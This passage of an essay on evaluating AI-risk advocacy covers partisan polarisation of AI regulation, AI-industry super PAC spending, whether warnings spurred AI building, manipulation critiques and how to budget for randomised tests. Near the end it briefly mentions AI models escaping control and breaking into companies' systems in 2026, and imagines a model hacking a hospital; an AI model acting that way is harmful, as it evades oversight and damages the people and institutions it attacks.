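Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed US state legislators in the winter of 2021–22. Of the 7,355 they emailed, 129 took part. About two-thirds thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and the parties hardly differed on this. They disagreed about how to regulate it, with 67 per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans choosing formal government regulation.

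The researchers also studied how particular laws passed. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required proof that software used to assess defendants before trial was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept one letting the public inspect how the software worked, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In 2021 Colorado passed a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms on a party-line vote. The next year, the state restricted facial recognition with some Republican support, after six academics testified in favour.

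Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI bills attract support from both parties more easily when they address a new problem than when they revive an old dispute, such as the one over racial justice. Losing control of AI is a new problem, which should help advocates. But many of them want a ban or a powerful regulator, and Republican legislators were much less keen on expanding the government's role.

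This evidence can't show whether AI risk campaigns polarise people. Only about 2 per cent of legislators replied to the survey, which predates ChatGPT, and all the case studies covered bills that became law. The September 2026 poll on Sanders's proposed ban is mildly reassuring, since Republicans supported it almost as often as voters overall. Support could still split along party lines once Republican leaders campaign against the ban.

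An organisation could test how much the messenger matters by describing the same bill to everyone and randomly naming Sanders, a Republican senator or nobody as its sponsor. It should also check whether its own film affects Democrats and Republicans differently. Detecting a five-point difference between the effects on the two parties requires about 12,500 people, four times as many as detecting a five-point effect on everyone. A small organisation could combine the results of several tests, provided it asked about party the same way each time.

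### Industry fights back

A campaign that frightens AI companies may also prompt them to spend more on opposing it. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited money on US elections), launched in August 2025 with backing from technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that the network's leaders said they faced "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the network's stated goals included countering "doomer" voices. It had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

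Those statements are evidence that advocacy contributed, but a group raising money has reason to exaggerate its opponents' strength. Its leaders also complained about a patchwork of regulation, and many state AI bills have nothing to do with catastrophe. The cryptocurrency industry had already built a large super PAC network, Fairshake, without facing a movement that warned of human extinction. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake as the model for the new AI groups. AI companies facing costly regulation would probably have organised in some form even without risk advocacy.

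MIRI's film and the October walkout cannot have prompted the creation of Leading the Future, because they came more than a year after it began. A likelier cause is the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models that AI safety advocates had helped to promote. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, later one of Leading the Future's main funders, organised a campaign against that bill, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. Advocacy may have provoked the industry mainly by producing bills, which advocates who want a law can hardly avoid.

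The 2026 elections suggest that the spending did less damage than advocates might have feared. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, including money from Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

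Win rates are a poor measure of the strength of such opposition. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent but had won only 10 of 18 competitive races. The rest of its wins came from backing favourites. Losses don't prove that the money had no effect, because the losing candidates might have done even worse without it. White also thinks much of the super PACs' power comes from lawmakers' fear of them. Election results don't show when a legislator quietly drops an AI bill to avoid being targeted as Bores was.

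Advocates can test for backlash on a smaller scale. Canada's public lobbying register names the members of parliament whom lobbyists have met, and ControlAI already briefs lawmakers there. If ControlAI briefed a new group of members in random order, it could check whether AI companies then met a larger share of the members briefed early than of those still waiting. The experiment would miss national responses such as a new super PAC. To study those responses, an evaluator would need process tracing, starting with when the main donors committed their money and which bills worried them.

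### Warnings that attract builders

The most serious accusation is that warnings about powerful AI persuaded people to build it. Someone who hears that superintelligence could destroy the world also hears that it is possible and enormously powerful, and may decide to build it before someone less careful does. Similarly, the anti-drug campaign's audience may have learned something from the warning that its makers didn't intend.

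The claim has some historical support. Early in 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and later that year he co-founded OpenAI. In 2023 he said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher who had been warning about AI for decades, had done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI. Altman credited him with interesting many people in the subject, helping the AI company DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a reason to embarrass a prominent critic, but his account is specific and he witnessed part of what he describes.

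States have reacted to warnings in this way before. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and the US government began to fund research. The letter's effect is uncertain, because the early funding was tiny and the programme expanded only after a British report in 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction drives investment in AI, and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and rapid development then made people worry. That fits the boom since 2022 well, but it can't explain the founding of OpenAI seven years earlier.

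We can't observe how the 2010s would have gone without the warnings. Faster chips and better algorithms might have drawn the same people into AI a year or two later, and the warnings also drew people into safety research. An evaluator would have to estimate both how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of the warnings and how much better prepared the world was when it did. Founders' recollections can help with the first question, but they are a weak basis for a numerical estimate.

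Today's campaigns are easier to test. The risk is greatest with computer science students, investors and governments, because few of the voters who watch a film could start an AI company. An organisation that gives university talks could randomly assign students to hear either its talk or a neutral one about AI, then send them all the same list of vacancies at AI companies, safety organisations and other employers. If 10 per cent of those who heard the neutral talk would click on a job building more powerful AI, the test would need about 1,800 students in each group to detect a rise to 13 per cent. ControlAI could brief lawmakers in random order, then count how many called for their country to build superintelligence before its rivals.

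### When critics call it manipulation

Some critics object to the campaigns' methods as well as their effects. David Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI. Fortune reported that his evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the US. China and the US differ in so many ways, including what people can safely tell a pollster, that we can infer almost nothing about advocacy funding from this gap. The *Nature* editorial's complaint about "fearmongering narratives" is harder to dismiss, because fear can change people's minds without giving them a good reason.

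Campaigners reply that they believe what they say, and that many people building AI have said it too. In 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Defenders of MIRI's film also argued that many people respond better when emotion comes before argument. These replies are reasonable, but people who sincerely believe a warning can still mislead others about it.

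An awareness campaign can leave people with false beliefs, as British health officials found with a heroin campaign in the 1980s. *Just say know* describes a survey of 700 young people, 95 per cent of whom had heard of the campaign. Respondents said they were less likely to accept heroin from a friend, but more of them also believed, wrongly, that using heroin inevitably led to death.

The website for MIRI's film tells visitors that AI companies' systems "are already escaping our control", which could mislead in a similar way. The line has some basis, since AI models did break into real companies' systems in 2026, but a visitor might conclude that rogue AIs are now running on the internet where nobody can stop them. MIRI could ask visitors what they think has happened, and rewrite the line if many of them get it wrong. It should also ask whether they think anything can still be done, since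 people who believe catastrophe is certain have little reason to write to a lawmaker.

A further test would show whether the film's effect depends on the information it leaves out. In the film experiment, researchers would also give a random half of each group a page listing the film's funders and the best objections to it. A critic would write the page, and both sides would check its facts. Suppose the film raises concern by ten points among people who don't read the page. If it still raises concern by eight points among those who do, the charge of manipulation looks weak. If the increase is only one point, MIRI should put the objections in the film.

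## Choosing which tests to run on a limited budget

No organisation can afford every test described so far, and some tests cost more than the mistakes they prevent. A workable rule is to test the most uncertain link between awareness work and outcomes, provided the result will arrive before a spending decision that it could change.

Requiring that a test's result could change spending rules out a surprising number of tests. If a group will keep making films whatever an experiment finds, because its staff are good at making them, the experiment wastes money. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?*, a blog post from a nonprofit that recommends charities, illustrates this with coffee shops. Someone who will buy coffee near the office every day for a year should try all five shops first, but a visitor in town for a weekend conference shouldn't bother.

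Before paying for a test, staff can write down what they would do after a good result and after a bad one. If the two plans are the same, they should skip the test. IDinsight's *Improving decisions about evidence* describes a more elaborate version of this check for development funders. Analysts simulate a proposed study thousands of times, count how often the result would change the funder's decision, and compare the money those changes would redirect with the cost of the study.

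### What a test is worth

Suppose an organisation has $1 million to spend on either a video campaign or briefings for lawmakers. Briefings yield 1 unit of benefit per dollar. The video yields 3 units per dollar if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and staff think the odds are even. Without a test, the video is the better bet:

1,000,000 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.5 million units

A $60,000 test would show for certain whether the video works. The organisation would then spend the remaining $940,000 on the video if it works and on briefings if it doesn't:

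940,000 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.88 million units

The $60,000 test adds 380,000 units on average, even though half the time it only confirms that the organisation's original plan was right. The same test would be worth running at any price below $250,000.

Real tests make mistakes. If r is the chance that the test gives the right answer, and the organisation acts on the result, the expected benefit is

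940,000 × (0.5 × 3r + 0.5 × 1)

| Chance that the test is right | Expected benefit | Compared with not testing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.88 million | +380,000 |
| 90% | 1.74 million | +240,000 |
| 80% | 1.60 million | +100,000 |
| 70% | 1.46 million | −40,000 |
| 60% | 1.41 million | −90,000 |

The test stops paying for itself when its reliability falls below about 73 per cent. At 60 per cent, the result can't change the decision, because even after a bad result the video would have a 40 per cent chance of working. That makes it worth 1.2 units per dollar, more than briefings. The organisation would make the video anyway, so it loses the $60,000. View counts probably belong in this bottom row as tests of whether a video changes minds.

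Testing can also be a mistake when staff already have good reason to be confident. If the video had a 90 per cent chance of working, the organisation could expect 2.7 million units without a test and 2.63 million with a perfect test.

*Estimating the Value of Evidence-Based Decision Making* (Abadie, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) derives a general version of this calculation and applies it to 4,857 headline tests by the website Upworthy. Halving the statistical variance of each test, which takes about twice as many people, would have made the testing only 8 per cent more valuable. A 50 per cent increase in the variance of the headlines' true effects would have made it 34 per cent more valuable. A group with a fixed number of participants may therefore learn more by testing several very different films than by precisely comparing two cuts of the same one.

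Abadie and colleagues also found that acting only on statistically significant gains lost roughly 30 per cent of the available value. If two films cost the same to show and the group must show one, it should pick the one with the better estimated effect, even if the difference could be due to chance. It needs a stricter standard of evidence before telling donors that the film works or assuring critics that it does no harm.

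The amount of money a result could redirect matters as much as the test's reliability. Brown, in *How does research affect philanthropy?*, gives a calculation from GiveWell for a $2 million study that could influence $100 million of grants over ten years. GiveWell put the chance of a persuasive result at 30 per cent. The money would then go to a programme 11 times as good as giving people cash, instead of one 10 times as good. Before discounting later benefits, the study's own value is

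0.3 × $100 million × (11 − 10) / $2 million = 15 times cash

Discounting lowers this to about 12, which is still better than spending the $2 million on the programme that is 10 times as good as cash. The study is worthwhile despite a 70 per cent chance of changing nothing, because it could affect how so much money is spent. A group with $200,000 a year could not justify the same study.

Simulations based on Swayable's archive of tests of political campaign advertisements suggest that a US Senate campaign should spend about 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on testing. The simulations assume that an advertisement that does better in a survey also does better on air, and nobody has shown that this holds for films about AI.

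### A volunteer group

The cost estimates for all three programmes assume $2,000 a week for staff, the rate Trazzi used for his own work, and about 52 cents a minute for survey participants, the rate Wilson paid. Both rates are low, and a survey sample that closely resembles the national population would cost more.

A volunteer group with 2,000 email subscribers can begin by checking whether people understand its leaflet (part of link 2). It could ask 20 strangers to read the leaflet and explain the argument in their own words, which takes a weekend and costs about $100. If fewer than half can explain why advanced AI might be dangerous, the group should rewrite the leaflet before printing more.

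To test link 3, the group can send two different appeals to random halves of its mailing list and count how many people in each half write to their representative. This takes two weeks and needs only volunteers' time. If 3 per cent write after one appeal, the group would probably detect a difference if 5.5 per cent write after the other. If fewer than 1 per cent write after either appeal, it should stop sending mass appeals and try phoning members instead.

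The group deals with too few lawmakers to run its own test of link 4, but it can ask its subscribers to take part in a larger organisation's experiment.

### A staff of about fifteen

An organisation this size spends roughly $1.6 million a year on salaries at the same rate. It could run the following three tests for about $58,000.

| Test | Links | Rough cost | Time | Result that should redirect money |
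|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised film experiment with a follow-up survey and a chance to email a representative | 2 and 3 | $38,000 | 2–3 months | The film adds less than three points to concern after four weeks: stop paying to promote it |
| Briefings in random order | 4 | $8,000 | 6 months | Fewer than one extra signature per ten briefings: move staff to constituents' letters |
| Process tracing of one finished campaign, chosen at random | 5 | $12,000 | 3 months | Confidence that the campaign mattered falls below 20 per cent: stop using the same tactic |

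The film experiment involves paying 4,000 people for ten minutes and 3,200 of them for a three-minute follow-up, and it takes six weeks of staff time. If the film's true effect is either nothing or six points, a three-point threshold would give the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. If the effect is either nothing or three points, the best threshold, 1.5 points, would give the right answer only 80 per cent of the time. The thresholds in the table are examples, and each organisation should work out how large an effect would beat its next best use of the money.

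The briefings experiment is cheap because the organisation would hold the meetings anyway. The $8,000 covers the random draw and someone to read parliamentary records without knowing who had been briefed. The six-month timeline is based on 100 willing lawmakers and 20 meetings a month, twice the pace of ControlAI's small British team.

Focus groups are quick enough to run before the film experiment. Engagious held its first session on 28 July and its last on 20 August, with time to rewrite the script in between.

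### A funder pooling several groups

A large funder can run tests that are too big for any single group.

| Test | Links | Rough cost | Time | Result that should redirect money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten films and a one-page text, with a shared comparison group | 2 and 3 | $180,000 | 3 months | A film does no better than the text: stop promoting it |
| Briefings and letters, alone and together, with 2,400 US state legislators | 4 | $210,000, plus the groups' usual work | About a year | Letters alone do as well as both: stop paying for briefings |
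| Local advertising that starts in random order | 1 to 3 | $2–4 million | About a year | The rise in concern costs more per person than other methods: stop buying advertising |
| Forecasters' estimates of a bill's effect, with a decoy bill | 6 | $24,000 | 1 month | The real bill does no better than the decoy: campaign for a different one |

The film test assigns 2,000 people to each film, 2,000 to the text and 6,000 to the comparison group. The organisations share the comparison group, so none has to recruit its own. Everyone answers the same questions, so the funder can compare the results directly. The legislators' experiment needs two researchers for a year, and the forecasting exercise needs a dozen forecasters for a week each.

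The lower figure for local advertising is roughly what the advertisements in Rick Perry's trial cost. The upper figure is a grant that Brown reports for a trial of payments to encourage vaccination at 167 clinics in Nigeria. That trial led to more than $100 million of further grants. Under the assumptions of the $1 million example, a $3 million trial that is right 80 per cent of the time pays for itself only if it guides at least $25 million of spending. Most funders of AI awareness work should therefore start with the other three tests.

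### Who reports the results

Organisations that raise money on their own results have a reason to report them selectively. In its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI claims that it "sparked two debates in the UK House of Lords" and that its work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. It also posted excerpts on a forum for AI safety researchers and invited donors to get in touch (ControlAI, 2026). The claims may well be true, but they are about the causes of single events, and an organisation writing to donors has little reason to add that the hearings might have happened anyway.

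An organisation that pre-registers a test should also promise a date for publishing the results, whatever they are. If ten groups each test a film that has no effect and publish only statistically significant gains, there is about a one in five chance that at least one will publish a false success for the others to copy.

A trial with disappointing results can save a lot of money. GiveWell contributed $250,000 to a trial of No Lean Season, a programme that helped poor villagers travel for seasonal work. The programme had no effect on migration in 2017 and raised it by 12 percentage points in 2018, compared with 22 to 40 points in earlier trials. Brown writes that GiveWell would probably have directed $5 million a year to the programme without this trial.

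An outside evaluator may not be independent, because one who hopes for another contract from the same organisation has a reason to report favourable results. It is better for a funder to choose the evaluator and pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The evaluator should control the random draw and the data, and be free to publish after the organisation has corrected factual errors and removed anything a lawmaker said in confidence. Funders also like to hear that their grants worked, so the evaluation plan should be public from the start.

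An outside evaluator may know too little about AI policy to judge which outcomes matter. The organisation can help choose them before the test begins, then leave the measurement to the evaluator.

### The case for judging advocates instead

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation research director, think funders should mostly stop evaluating individual campaigns. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they compare two large American campaigns with similar strategies. One ended in the 2010 health care reform, while the other failed even to get a climate bill to the Senate floor. They suggest the difference may have been mainly luck.

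If so, a funder who copies the winner's tactics learns little. Teles and Schmitt add that most campaigns fail, that opponents adapt to tactics that work, and that an issue can make no progress for decades before an opportunity suddenly appears. They advise funders to back many different efforts, judge the whole portfolio over a long period, and evaluate the advocates rather than their campaigns. In their view, a good organisation can read political changes and adapt to them, and only an evaluator who knows the people and politics involved can recognise that ability.

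Staff at the Walton Family Foundation disagreed with Teles and Schmitt in a later Stanford Social Innovation Review article, arguing that advocacy groups can set measurable goals in advance. Their example was a group's report on teacher quality, which the foundation had funded. They considered it clear evidence of impact that the US education secretary cited the report in a speech. For the group's next report, they measured media coverage and downloads. Citations, coverage and downloads show that people encountered the reports, but not whether the education secretary would have held the same views without them. The example therefore supports Teles and Schmitt's complaint about easy metrics more than it answers it.

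But Teles and Schmitt's alternative has a similar weakness, because it is hard to tell skilled advocates from lucky ones. Suppose one organisation wins 20 per cent of its campaigns and another wins 10 per cent. After ten campaigns each, there is only about a 62 per cent chance that the better one will have won more. Few AI risk groups have finished ten campaigns. A funder can ask other advocates whom they respect, but Teles and Schmitt warn that rivals may be too harsh and friends too generous.

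Their argument is strongest for link 5, where each law has many causes and there are few laws to compare. It is much weaker for links 2 to 4. Luck affects whether a particular lawmaker signs a statement, but it largely averages out when an organisation briefs hundreds of lawmakers in random order.

In Firetail's interview *A shield not a sword*, Teles says "I'm not a complete measurement nihilist" and supports measurement that helps an organisation improve. He worries that it turns into an audit once donors start looking. A funder could reduce that pressure by promising not to cut a group's total grant over one bad result, as long as the group publishes the result and moves the money to something better.

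### Rare opportunities and the cost of delay

Advocates may have only a few weeks in which a law can pass, and a group that spends them waiting for survey results could miss its chance. *What AI companies want*, an article on AI companies' election spending, reported during the 2026 primaries that Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation that year because it had so few working days left.

In the $1 million example, the decisive test is worthwhile unless waiting for it destroys more than about 20 per cent of the work's value. If the test is only 80 per cent reliable, the limit falls to about 6 per cent. This is a strong argument against holding back a film during an important vote to run a mediocre experiment.

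Organisations that train people for careers in AI safety have faced a similar choice. In 2026, after the field had spent at least $70 million on such programmes, an evaluation specialist examined 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison with people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their results. When the organisations discussed what would have happened without their programmes, they relied on participants' opinions. Asking viewers whether a film changed their minds has the same weakness.

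The training programmes already score their applicants and reject most of them, so they could compare where people who narrowly got in and people who narrowly missed a place are working now. Nobody would have to wait or give up a place, as they might if participants were chosen at random. A defender of the programmes objected to random selection on the grounds that every group of trainees matters if human-level AI is only a few years away. Each programme is small, so several would have to pool their data.

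The comparison would leave out the strongest applicants, who may account for most of a programme's value. Similarly, in advocacy, one lawmaker who spends two years pushing a bill through a committee could matter more than fifty who sign a statement, but an average across all briefed lawmakers would barely reflect her contribution. An organisation should therefore also use process tracing to study its few most active supporters individually.

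The objection that testing delays the work applies least to briefings given in random order, because the organisation can't meet everyone at once anyway. Mailing-list tests take only days, and process tracing happens after the decision, so it doesn't hold up the work. Film experiments are also practical if the organisation runs them in quiet months, so that it has a tested film ready when an opportunity comes. Year-long advertising trials are much harder to justify if the important decisions are expected within that year.

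If a model hacks a hospital and parliament schedules an emergency debate, an organisation should brief every lawmaker it can reach instead of following a random briefing order. It can still record whom it briefed and when, and save its emails and drafts for an evaluator to examine.
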